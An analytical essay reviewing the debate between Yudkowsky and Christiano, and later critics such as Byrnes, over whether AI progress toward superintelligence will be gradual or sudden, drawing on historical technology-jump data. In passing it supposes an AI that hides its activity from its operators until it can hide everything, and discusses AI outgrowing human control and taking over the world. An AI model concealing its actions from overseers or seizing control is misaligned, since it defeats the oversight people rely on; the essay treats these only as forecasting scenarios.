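Yudkowsky began his reply with line-by-line comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. He accepted that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would come first, but denied that its effects would be almost as large. He said that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has less than 10% of the impact.

Yudkowsky gave several examples. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with 10% of Amazon's value. The first nuclear reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and the predecessor that fell just short of a self-sustaining reaction was the same pile an hour earlier.

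Bitcoin and Amazon are weaker cases than they seem. Both operate in markets where people prefer what everyone else uses, so a rival can be nearly as good and still get almost none of the business. Both also started small. Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions a few years earlier, and an observer could have watched it grow, much as Christiano would predict.

The reactor is a better example because the threshold is physical. In a pile of uranium, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by about 0.2%. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. If AI improves AI in a similar way, a tiny improvement in the technology could turn a process that dies out into one that runs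 away.

How sudden this is depends on how long a generation lasts. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. If a generation takes a tenth of a second, doubling takes a little over a minute. If each generation were instead a month of AI research, doubling would take about 58 years, and developers would have plenty of time to push the factor higher while everyone watched. The threshold would be just as sharp, but crossing it would have no dramatic immediate effect. So the analogy supports a sudden takeoff only if AI's cycles of self-improvement are short, or if the factor rises quickly after it passes 1.

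Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superhuman levels in two years would exist before one able to do so in two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano thought the gap would be long enough for the slower AI to finish improving itself before the faster one existed. He roughly guessed that the time required was halving each year, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours. Yudkowsky thought the gap could be shorter than two years. Neither had data on this. Christiano was extrapolating from the pace of hardware and software, while Yudkowsky was reasoning from the rise of humans, whose brains, he argued, are only modestly different from those of chimpanzees.

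Yudkowsky also expected abrupt effects even without self-improvement, because some improvements matter little until they cross a threshold. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. He argued that governments block many modest improvements, so an invention must often be good enough to get around them before it has much effect. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency that ran into legal trouble, would also have been illegal, but Bitcoin escaped regulators for long enough to become enormous.

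This point seems right, and a crowded field does little to answer it. Even if a thousand teams improve self-driving cars in tiny steps, the cars can still become useful all at once. But users and regulators have different requirements, so in a large economy the thresholds are usually spread out. The 99% car might be useful in a mine or a fenced-off city long before it was allowed in London. AI would have its effects all at once only if most of the important thresholds were close together, or if one of them mattered more than all the rest. Yudkowsky expected the latter.

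### An innovation or an industry

Looking back over the argument, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano were picturing different kinds of thing. He thought of AGI as an innovation, like the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which either flies or doesn't. Christiano thought of it as an industry, like chipmaking, in which many companies add small improvements and the total rises by a predictable amount each year. Christiano agreed that this was a fair description. He said that innovations rarely have a big impact while they are still innovations. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then there was an aircraft industry.

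Christiano thought a breakthrough as sudden as nuclear weapons was the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone could make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual by choosing the right graph, such as destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry. Christiano answered that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, and that it took a few more years and tens of billions more before the bombs were clearly a cheaper way to destroy things than ordinary munitions.

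Yudkowsky also denied that money and people are spread evenly across a large field. In his view, new technologies very often appear as prototypes in parts of big fields where too few people are working for anyone to be close behind. His examples were the Wright brothers, compared with everything the world was spending on ways to travel, and the first atomic pile, compared with all military research. He thought the world could spend a trillion dollars on something called AI research, and the decisive prototype could still come from a team "off to one side" that had received almost none of that money. Somebody might put $1 billion into the right path before anyone else had put in $100 million. Christiano's view rules this out, or at least makes it very unlikely.

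Money also can't always buy more researchers of the right kind. Yudkowsky said that the core group on a hard project often doesn't work well beyond about 50 people, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had an advantage its rivals lacked even though they were competing to invest billions. Christiano accepted that someone could still pull ahead in an industry that invests hundreds of billions, but thought it would be hard. But the TSMC example only shows that one company can stay ahead in a crowded industry, which it could do even if each of its advances were small.

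Yudkowsky doubted that investors in AI would notice the right path early, since traders in financial markets can be late. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, several weeks before the markets reacted sharply to them, even though far more people can trade a share than can start an AI laboratory. Christiano pointed out that the whole American market had moved by only a few per cent, and Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself.

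### Why investors might back the wrong thing

Yudkowsky's most detailed argument that investment could come late was an analogy with cheetahs. He imagined an investor in the distant past who wanted fast runners. Brains were producing general intelligence, which was valuable, but a small amount of it doesn't make an animal fast. As late as a thousand years ago, no human could travel faster than a cheetah. A sensible investor would have kept breeding cheetahs and ignored humans until shortly before humans built cars. Similarly, companies might invest heavily in better factory robots while a more general kind of AI remained useless for factory work until very late.

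Christiano thought the cheetah story left out the most important use of intelligence. A weak general AI might be a poor factory robot but still be good at helping people design robots or do AI research. He thought a mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable" for research, and so would attract huge investment years before it could outgrow human control. The story has no equivalent of this, because early humans couldn't help evolution produce better cheetahs.

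This is a good reply if weak general AI turns out to be useful in research. But that depends on how AI works, and having many researchers in the field doesn't guarantee it. If more general AI were useless for research until it was nearly complete, funding would come late and Yudkowsky's story would apply. Discussing a closely related dispute about how useful brains are to animals without tools, Christiano said that enough changes in his beliefs about the nature of AI would also change his view of continuity.

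### How far a base rate can go

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, asked how any argument about efficient research markets could make a sudden arrival of AGI seem absurd. He imagined an alien announcing in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs able to destroy a city. In his example, nobody could have worked out how much more powerful such bombs might be by studying the history of boats and buildings, because that depended on the physics. He added that people in an efficient market can still be surprised by facts that nobody has discovered.

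Rohin Shah defended using the history of technology to forecast AI. If one past technology in twenty had caused a sudden, huge change, he would start with a 5% chance for the next one and adjust as he learned details. "Entirely new physics" would be a reason to raise that estimate. He hadn't seen a comparable reason for future AI, which looked to him like existing AI on a larger scale. Bensinger thought the relevant precedent was the human mind, which did take over the world, and that the record of steam engines and telescopes was almost irrelevant.

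Shah's position seems more reasonable for somebody who knows little about how AI works, but a starting estimate like this is easy to change. It is a reason to ask Yudkowsky for evidence of a special threshold, but very little reason to dismiss any evidence he has. Christiano's own odds for a sudden takeoff were already several times higher than 5%.

### Can any jump be explained away as "uncrowded"?

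Yudkowsky complained that no result could count against Christiano's view, because Christiano could explain any sudden AI advance by saying that few people had been working on it. In November Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would have to "defy or excuse" a large enough gain by EfficientZero. He argued that if jumps in unprofitable areas didn't count against Christiano, smooth progress in equally unprofitable areas shouldn't count in his favour. He was right, and it means that neither side can use much of the evidence from academic benchmarks.

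A commenter recast the complaint as a question about where a field's boundaries lie. In 1903 very few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on balloons and airships, so it is unclear whether flight was a crowded field. After a sudden leap to powerful AI, a defender of the continuity view could always say that the method behind it, "Technology X", had been a separate field with only a handful of people.

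Christiano said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly and unexpectedly overtook the state of the art at any task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. Because this defines the field by its task, nobody can narrow the field afterwards to include only the winners. The Wright brothers are not a counterexample, since their first aeroplane was worse than an airship at carrying passengers. Christiano conceded that such upsets sometimes happen but thought they made up a minority of progress.

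However, Christiano never gave a level of spending or staffing above which a jump would count as a serious failure of his view, and his strongest commitments applied only to fields much more crowded than any part of AI was in 2021. For nearly everything happening in AI at the time, he therefore expected only that jumps would be fairly unusual. He did say that if DeepMind had made a serious effort at EfficientZero's task and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. But he gave this number after seeing the result, and applying it required facts about DeepMind's internal priorities.

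Yudkowsky had a related complaint about smooth graphs. "Trend lines permit anything," he told Christiano and colleagues, because after any surprise somebody can find a quantity that was rising steadily all along. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave an example in the comments under Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano. One reader had argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend on a standard test of predicting text. Gwern replied that a straight line on that test had not helped anyone predict what GPT-3 would be able to do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. This is a strong objection to using such graphs as evidence that the practical effects of AI are foreseeable, but a weaker one to Christiano himself, who offered to forecast revenue, wages and the sizes of industries as well as test scores.

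The texts partly support Yudkowsky's complaint. Christiano named events that his view rules out, but hardly any of them could have happened by 2021.

### Does the discontinuity view rule out enough?

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept accusing people like him of being taken by surprise without saying beforehand what would surprise them. He offered to bet on almost anything, including test scores, the economic value of language models and who would reach some milestone first. Yudkowsky mostly declined. He said he didn't know much about the period before the end, and expected to forecast the next few years with the same standard methods as any good forecaster. Asked about Codex, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

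Christiano pointed out that if he and Yudkowsky made the same forecasts about everything before AGI, Yudkowsky couldn't claim a better track record.

Yudkowsky had a principled reason for not making some of the missing predictions. Christiano argued that if an AI able to end the world could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky expected regulation and inertia to hold such products back, so he didn't predict sudden fortunes, which would have been the easiest sign to look for. He may be right about those obstacles, but this leaves very few ways to test his view before the final stage.

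Yudkowsky was more definite about what it would take to get beyond GPT-3. He expected its failure to really understand what was going on to disappear only after a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought that larger models and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. But when Christiano listed possible changes and asked which were big, Yudkowsky called so many of them big that, as Christiano noted, such changes were already happening more than once a year. By that standard, almost any future would include one. Yudkowsky also wouldn't say more precisely which ideas he thought important, because he didn't want to help anyone build them, so outsiders can't check this part of his view.

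Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first performing a narrow task competently to surpassing the best humans at it. He also said that observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's view if spending on individual AGI projects passed $50 billion, and that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times more likely if Christiano was right. He allowed that AGI might come directly from the work attracting heavy investment, though he thought this was less like the history of technology he knew. In November he said that a small team could still overtake several laboratories with far larger budgets, but that he didn't mainly expect this because many of the recent interesting results had come from people spending huge amounts on computing power.

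Christiano's complaint is therefore the better supported of the two, largely because Yudkowsky said much of it himself. The discontinuity view could still be true, since someone can be right that sudden jumps happen without being able to predict when. But Yudkowsky can't claim much credit for an occasional surprise, because he gave other outcomes a good chance as well.

If both sides state their odds, we can work out how much credit each should get. Suppose Christiano gives a 10% chance to a large jump in some area of AI in a given year and Yudkowsky gives it 25%. A jump then favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5. A year without one favours Christiano by a factor of 1.2 (90% divided by 75%), so it takes about five such years to cancel one jump. Yudkowsky said he could not have picked out Go in 2015 as the trend about to break, and that he would need to bet on a whole portfolio of trends. Christiano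 was willing to do that if anyone could find a way to count how many trends broke upwards.

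## The objection that deep insights cannot be smoothed, and the replies

Most of Christiano's critics accept that a valuable field attracts many researchers, who soon find the easy improvements. They doubt that having many researchers helps much in finding a deep insight. They rely on quite different claims about investors, talent and why fields get crowded, and some of their objections are much better than others.

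### Facts that nobody has discovered

Bensinger imagines an alien who announces in 1800 that new physics will allow city-destroying bombs. The example raises the questions of how powerful the bombs would be and who would build them. Nuclear weapons took a huge government project because the physics requires rare materials and a lot of engineering. If the physics had made the bomb easy to build but hard to think of, Bensinger argued, one person might have worked it out alone, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

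Bensinger said he would understand Christiano calling sudden AGI absurd if Christiano had strong evidence that researchers already knew the route to AGI. He didn't see how the efficiency of research could justify the same confidence.

Shah replied that we can use a regularity without knowing its cause. If people in a great many fields hardly ever discover facts with an immediate large effect, there is probably a reason, and it probably applies to AI too. He compared this to estimating the chance that Alice, a randomly chosen American, has a fake skeleton hidden at home. Someone who knows nothing else about Alice can put the chance below 10%, but should raise it a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah's 5% for a sudden, huge change from AI was likewise a starting estimate, and he had found no comparable evidence for raising it.

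Bensinger thought the rise of humans was an example of a sudden jump. He argued that the rarity of such jumps across most fields is no reason to doubt one in AI if AI is a field where they happen, just as the fact that most shops don't sell books is no reason to doubt that you will find one in a bookshop. Shah asked why human-level intelligence should be a special point, since nobody expects anything strange to happen when engineers first build a bridge longer than ten metres.

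The 5% figure is uncertain. One reader got 24% from AI Impacts' historical cases, and Shah gave three reasons for a lower figure for AI. AI had no equivalent of new physics, people had already worked on it for 60 years, and a jump at the human level is a more specific prediction than a jump somewhere along the way. The last reason is the best, and the second is weak because the field was tiny for most of those 60 years.

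Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, worried about applying Bensinger's approach in practice. If an unknown fact about physics is enough to give a breakthrough more than a 5% chance, he didn't see how to avoid giving a 5% chance to many startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. The investor Peter Thiel has backed many such companies in physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to its original vision.

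Ngo's distinction seems the most useful. We can't learn from the history of steam engines how powerful a new kind of machine will be, but we can learn how rarely people make great leaps of insight. If one path to AGI needs such a leap and another doesn't, people are more likely to get there by the path that doesn't. Bensinger answered that he still wouldn't know how big the explosion at the end of either path would be. Both points are right, because Bensinger was talking about the size of the step and Ngo about how people are likely to reach it.

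The Wiles example is also weaker than it seems. Wiles began in 1986, after other mathematicians had publicly shown that the theorem would follow from a well-known conjecture, and he later needed a former student's help to repair a gap in the proof. Even so, hardly any of his colleagues knew he was close. Bensinger's objection therefore shows that surprises are possible even in a crowded field. Christiano already allowed for this when he gave a 10–20% probability to Yudkowsky's kind of world, and the objection alone gives no reason to raise that estimate.

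### Value that shows late

In Yudkowsky's cheetah analogy, investors ignore general intelligence because early humans can't win races. Christiano replied that a mediocre general AI would already be valuable for research. To find out where they differed, he imagined a series of AGIs, each better than the last, ending with one that takes over the world. He asked which would be the first to replace the people who design robots, and whether it would arrive two years before the takeover or one hour. Yudkowsky did not expect the gap to be as short as an hour, but if an AI could replace those people, it sounded to him like the world was about to end or had already ended. Christiano expected AI to be important for research years earlier.

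In the comments, Gwern objected to Christiano's remark that nobody invests in better cheetahs. People have bred horses for speed for thousands of years, and rulers spent fortunes on it because cavalry won wars. Quarter horses, bred for races of 20 to 30 seconds, now reach about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's 60. But none of that spending produced the car, and an investor a century ago who projected steady progress in horse-breeding would have been badly wrong about the future of transport.

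Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes an established one, but said this usually happens without a sudden jump. He pointed out that there were many bad cars before there were good ones. Another reader thought this example weakened Christiano's case, because people spend little on a method while it is inferior, so many easy improvements remain when it becomes competitive and funding shifts to it.

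Christiano gave solar power, fusion, digital computers and self-driving cars as examples of technologies that attracted serious speculative investment well before the crossover point. Fusion is a particularly good example because governments have paid for decades of research on reactors that have never competed with ordinary power stations.

But in all these cases investors could see what the new technology was for. An early car is obviously a bad car, and a fusion experiment is obviously an attempt at a power station. Yudkowsky's investors would find this harder to see, because a small amount of general intelligence doesn't look like a bad cheetah. So people are likely to invest early only if they recognise a weak general AI as a poor version of something valuable. In Christiano's account, whether they do depends on how useful it is in research.

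### More researchers without more insight

Yudkowsky's remark that a core group gains little beyond about 50 people was about single projects, but he had a similar doubt about whole fields. He guessed in 2021 that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, most of them applying existing techniques to another language or looking for a small change that would beat the record by 1.2% and get them a publication. GPT-3 seemed to him to understand text well enough to allow much better translation, and he believed people could fail to notice this indefinitely. Christiano asked why that had a 50% chance of happening in transformative AI but under 10% in translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed.

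Yudkowsky also argued that exceptional people have few near equals. He said that Steve Jobs had almost unlimited money to offer but could not find anyone with 90% of his taste in design to take over Apple. Yudkowsky had spent years writing essays, partly in the hope of producing more people like himself, and judged that he had largely failed. He thought such people were rare because they have to pass several thresholds at once. If there are gaps in ability between the best of eight billion people, whose brains have nearly the same design, the gaps between the best of a much smaller number of AI projects should be wider.

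The arithmetic behind this is sound. If a job needs somebody in the top 1% on three unrelated traits, about 8,000 people alive today qualify. If it needs five such traits, the expected number is below one. Carl Shulman, another participant in the chats, agreed that the number of candidates falls extremely fast as the requirements multiply. But he thought forecasters should also look at data on how far ahead leading companies get, which suggested to him that their technology is usually months to a few years ahead of their competitors'.

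Christiano said he was predicting the measured performance of technologies. He saw no need to infer it from the careers of chief executives when there was plenty of direct evidence. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had looked at the results before choosing which domains his prediction covered. He compared this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when identifying such an occasion involves looking at the coin.

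The evidence about Jobs is thin. Yudkowsky was relying on what a colleague had told him in person, and Ngo pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy. A reader added that a second Jobs would probably rather start a company than run someone else's. Still, Yudkowsky is probably right that a field's headcount overstates how many people in it are looking for new ideas. A shortage of such people could delay a discovery without making it bigger. It would give the discoverer a long lead only if rivals also found the idea hard to copy, and copying usually takes much less talent than inventing.

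In one small example, people at a rich laboratory missed the value of the idea behind EfficientZero, the Atari program of 2021, but the outsiders who recognized it had almost no lead. Christiano noticed that a DeepMind group had done much the same work that year, and guessed that it had published because someone else got there first. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, then heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the idea earlier, when they weren't concerned with learning from little data. It hadn't helped, and they had apparently ignored it for a while.

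### Byrnes's undiscovered paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives a much more specific account of what the crowd might be missing. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different paradigm, closer to how the brain learns, will. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people went on to invent farming and computers without any change to that design. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's learning method, which definitely exists, and haven't found it. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation with any modern practical use.

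Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable, but he gives exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

Byrnes also pointed out that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. A bigger search may find such a proof sooner, but it doesn't turn the proof into a series of small, useful steps.

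In an earlier discussion, Byrnes gave the example of belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities by passing messages between them. Judea Pearl published it in 1982, and Byrnes asked why nobody had done so in 1962, or even 1922. When a reader answered that the method had little use before computers, Byrnes pointed to the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies. Its modern form dates from 1965, but Carl Friedrich Gauss had the basic idea in 1805. Byrnes also thought that a 1960s computer could have run belief propagation. These cases show that simple ideas can go undiscovered or unused for decades, but they are weaker evidence about crowded fields, because very few people in 1962 were working on how machines should reason with probabilities.

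Byrnes explains well why investors might be late to the next paradigm. Language models are useful early because they learn by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities almost from nothing, and few people would take an interest until it could do something language models couldn't. By then, he thinks, it would be nearly finished. He estimates that making it superintelligent would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research over at most about two years, and that it might happen within a single training run. He expects training to need about a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups could do it.

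If he is right, money in AI can have the opposite effect from the one Christiano expects, because the more useful the established paradigm becomes, the better a new one has to be before anybody will pay for it.

The most detailed reply under the essay came from a critic who expected a weaker version of the new paradigm to appear first, quite possibly combined with language models. The critic said that the basic recipe for language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but that getting from there to current systems still took many years of research. The critic also expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

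Byrnes had challenged gradualists to name the bottleneck that would slow a new paradigm down after it became impressive. The critic answered that it would be efficiency, because the first systems might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime. At the rates of improvement estimated for AI, closing that gap would take a little over six years at the low end (threefold a year) and under two years at the high end (60-fold a year). Byrnes would object that these rates come from language models. In a July 2026 addition, he argued that language models' long run of improvements, to the extent that it is real, reflects a dependence on data and computing power that brain-like AI wouldn't share.

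Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so researchers who had found only some of them should already have a weaker AI. The commenter admitted that one of the 20 might provide most of the value. Someone else pointed out that the steam engine's inventors improved it gradually, but engineers who copy a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. This is a good answer, because researchers who study the brain won't necessarily find its parts in the order in which they evolved.

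The critic also estimated that a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from skilled amateur to far beyond any human. Whether this makes progress gradual depends on how much computing power the first skilled system uses. A laboratory that is already using its largest cluster can't easily find 300 times more, but if the system runs on a single machine, a large company could supply the difference in a day.

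The disagreement is largely about how efficient the new paradigm would be when people first take it seriously. Byrnes bases his figures on his reading of neuroscience, and he declines to defend several of them in the essay. His conclusion about the size of the jump also becomes weaker as language models improve, because a new method then has to overtake a higher state of the art. Those improvements don't weaken his worry about foreseeability in the same way, since he expects the decisive research to look like a minor specialty until very late.

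### Drawing the field's borders afterwards

The critic who imagined an unexpected "Technology X" behind powerful AI began by asking why small companies so often beat large ones if crowded fields have no surprises. A defender can reply that a successful startup was the only one working on its particular problem, but could equally have defined the field as all of software, which was crowded. Yudkowsky thought the software industry of 1980 to 2000 refuted Christiano, because small teams kept beating large corporations.

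One reader answered that a fair test would include the startups that failed. If startups as a group returned 100% a year while the rest of the economy returned 5%, that would be strong evidence against the idea that people find valuable opportunities. A 10% return would look like an ordinary reward for risk. The critic replied that ordinary returns would show only that investors' expectations are reasonable on average. A lottery has a steady expected value even though one ticket wins the jackpot. The critic is right, so financial returns can't show whether technical progress is smooth.

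Christiano replied that startups that make rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technical goal account for a very small share of all technological progress. If the task defines the field's borders, as he proposed, crowdedness depends on everything people spend on the task, including money spent on losing methods. A forecaster can add up that spending before anyone knows which method will win.

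His remarks on machine translation show how this would work. Asked how surprised he would be if a new company suddenly beat everyone, he said he would first have to learn how much Google spent on translation and how much it earned from it. He found it quite plausible that ten competent people could do significantly better than Google Translate. If Google turned out to be spending little on translation, their success would not count much against his view. This answer is frustrating, but it depends on facts that exist in advance and that anyone with access to them could check.

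The breadth of the task still matters, because a narrow task makes progress look jumpy, while a very broad one, such as making money, averages out nearly every jump. The critic accepted that averaging over subfields reduces the noise, but thought a few subfields matter so much that a fair average would still be jumpy. The practical solution is to name several tasks of different breadth beforehand and report progress on all of them. Christiano came close to this by offering to bet on many specific measures, but he never fixed a list.

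The critic's last example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If the laws of physics had allowed it to destroy the Earth, nobody could have ruled this out by pointing to its cost, a small fraction of world output. Christiano replied that he was predicting AI's performance, not claiming that AI was safe or even that the danger would appear gradually. Another reader thought performance and danger were connected, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous could also earn billions. That seems likely for AI that threatens people by outthinking them. But a narrower system could be dangerous without being worth much, and total spending would then be a poor guide to the danger.

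### Which came first, the crowd or the small steps

The same critic suspected that gradualists had reversed cause and effect. When a field has many small improvements left, people of ordinary ability can contribute and get paid for it, so many join. Most people stay away from a field with only a few large improvements left, because hardly anyone can make progress in it. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly even if the number of researchers had no effect on smoothness. From the size of the AI workforce, we could infer what kind of progress AI is making now, but we could infer little about whether a big insight is still to come.

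Suppose that half of all valuable fields have many small improvements left and progress smoothly, while the other half have a few large ones and progress in jumps. If 90% of the first group and 45% of the second become crowded, two-thirds of crowded fields will progress smoothly, even though crowding has no effect on how any field progresses. Paying thousands of researchers to enter a field from the second group would not make its progress any smoother.

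Christiano's premise that valuable problems attract people partly answers the objection. If researchers come to AI because of its value, they will come whether its remaining improvements are small or large. The critic's explanation is then much weaker, since crowded fields would no longer be a selection of the easy ones. But the crowd is also no longer evidence that the remaining steps are small, so Christiano has to rely entirely on what the crowd does, such as using up the easy gains and paying for weak early versions.

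This objection is harder to answer than the one about borders, because simply comparing crowded and uncrowded fields can't settle it. The best test would be to find a field that suddenly received a lot of money for outside reasons, such as a war or a government decision, and see whether its progress became smoother. For AI, the risk is that researchers came for the steady gains from language models. When those gains run out, enough researchers would stay to keep the search for the next idea large, but many of them would have skills suited to the old one.

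### A steeper slope or a higher level

The critic suggests that a new idea usually changes the trend in performance without causing a jump. In calculus terms, the performance curve is continuous but has a discontinuous derivative. The idea needs a lot of detailed work before it performs well, so the rate of improvement changes first.

For example, suppose performance has been doubling every year, and a new idea makes it quadruple every year from now on. After one year, performance is four times today's level instead of twice, which is one year ahead of the old trend. After five years, it is 1,024 times today's level instead of 32, which is five years ahead. Performance doesn't jump on any single day, but a five-year forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of 32. If the new idea raised the level of performance instead of its growth rate, the whole 32-fold gain could come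 at once.

A commenter suggested sorting algorithms as a case in which a new idea brings an enormous gain. To put a million items in order, an insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons on average, while a merge sort needs about 20 million. For ten items the difference is small, so the merge sort's advantage grows with the size of the task, as the Transformer's seems to have grown with computing budgets. Christiano guessed that across algorithms people care about, roughly 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. The commenter ended up agreeing that performance moves more continuously than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money and work.

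One gradualist in the comments thought that someone who followed the trends of both the old and new methods could identify the winning technology at least three years before it produced transformative AI. The critic agreed that some warning was likely but doubted it would be long enough. A technology goes from a theoretical idea to a proof of concept, then a laboratory record, then a commercial product, and AI might become dangerous before the last stage. The gap between idea and working system also tends to be shorter in software than in other fields. The critic therefore thought progress over the next year was fairly predictable, but wouldn't have been very surprised by a Technology X within the decade.

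The critic's position is the more defensible of the two. The critic accepts nearly everything Christiano says about the state of the art, but shows that smooth progress may be foreseeable only a few years ahead. This also explains why both sides can see the same history as support for their view, since a graph of progress can have no jumps even when a few changes in slope account for most of its later height.

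The 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* goes further and argues that the next paradigm may not even change the trend. It estimates timing by assuming that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. Nine years after the Transformer, this gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. These figures fit a rule in which a period that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. New ideas may get harder to find, but the number of researchers also grows, and the essay argues that the two effects usually cancel. If language models stop improving, it predicts that laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and that progress will then continue from where it stopped at about the same rate.

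The first part is a reasonable rough estimate of when a new paradigm might come. The second is much less secure because it assumes that one of the existing proposals will work, which Byrnes doubts. The essay also notes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that a laboratory could now give a new method enormous computing power almost immediately. That supports a short delay, but it undermines the prediction of an unchanged rate. Developers who already own the data centres could do several years' worth of scaling on a promising method in a few months, so progress that would once have looked like a steeper slope would look much more like a jump.

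## Evidence from past technologies and large scientific fields

The largest attempt to count sudden jumps in past technologies is a survey that AI Impacts last substantially updated in 2020. It covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the price of books, and found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, including 39 worth at least a century. But many of them came from patchy or erratic records, in which a new point can easily land far from the earlier trend. Only ten events clearly broke with a well-established trend by a century or more of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental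 missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

### How common jumps are

These counts overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for graphs with abrupt rises. About a third of the trends it then studied contained at least one large, clear jump, which is closer to an upper limit for technology in general than to an estimate. Grace's figures give the average trend about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, yet these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the trends. Christiano expects jumps to make up a minority of progress, which is consistent with this share, but 14% is a lot to come only from jumps equal to a century or more of progress.

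The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a less selective count. It takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judges, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, whether each had ever made a sudden jump in progress. Nineteen had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had jumps that seemed big. The essay's rough guess is that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, which gives 8%, not far from the 5% that Rohin Shah used as a starting estimate. These are one person's quick judgments, and the essay notes that somebody interested in jumps may see too many of them.

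The essay's data also allow a crude test of whether crowded fields have fewer big jumps. In the comments, the author noted that broad fields could attract more talent and money than narrow ones, and compared the two. Both had big jumps 24% of the time, which works out to 5 of 21 broad fields and 7 of 29 narrow ones. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad fields. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference, and a broad field isn't always a crowded one, but the comparison doesn't support the argument that crowding makes big jumps less likely.

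Long performance records show smoother progress. Researchers have reliable records for more than 30 technologies, most of which have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond showed in 2016 that such trends behave like random walks around an exponential curve. Progress is faster than expected in some years and slower in others, and a good year permanently raises the level from which the next year starts. But these technologies account for less than 15% of American patents, and people probably keep good records mainly for established industries.

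All of these collections favour technologies that succeeded, because those are the ones Wikipedia's editors and AI Impacts' correspondents remembered. The lists therefore leave out ideas that people could have used decades earlier but overlooked.

### One jump worked through

In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at 106 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. An ocean liner had set the previous record of about 26 knots in 1909, so the gain was 80 knots. To measure a jump like this, AI Impacts calculates how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. AI Impacts' figure for this flight is 351 years, which matches a straight-line trend of about 0.22 knots a year, at which 80 knots would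 take 361 years, less the ten years since 1909.

The figure of 351 years is much less precise than it looks, because other reasonable trends give quite different answers. The liner Oregon held the record in 1884 at 18.6 knots, so liners had gained about 0.3 knots a year since then. At that rate, the flight was about 260 years ahead of schedule. If liners instead gained a constant percentage each year from 1884, the flight was only about 95 years ahead, just below the threshold for a large jump. The flight was a big step under any of these assumptions.

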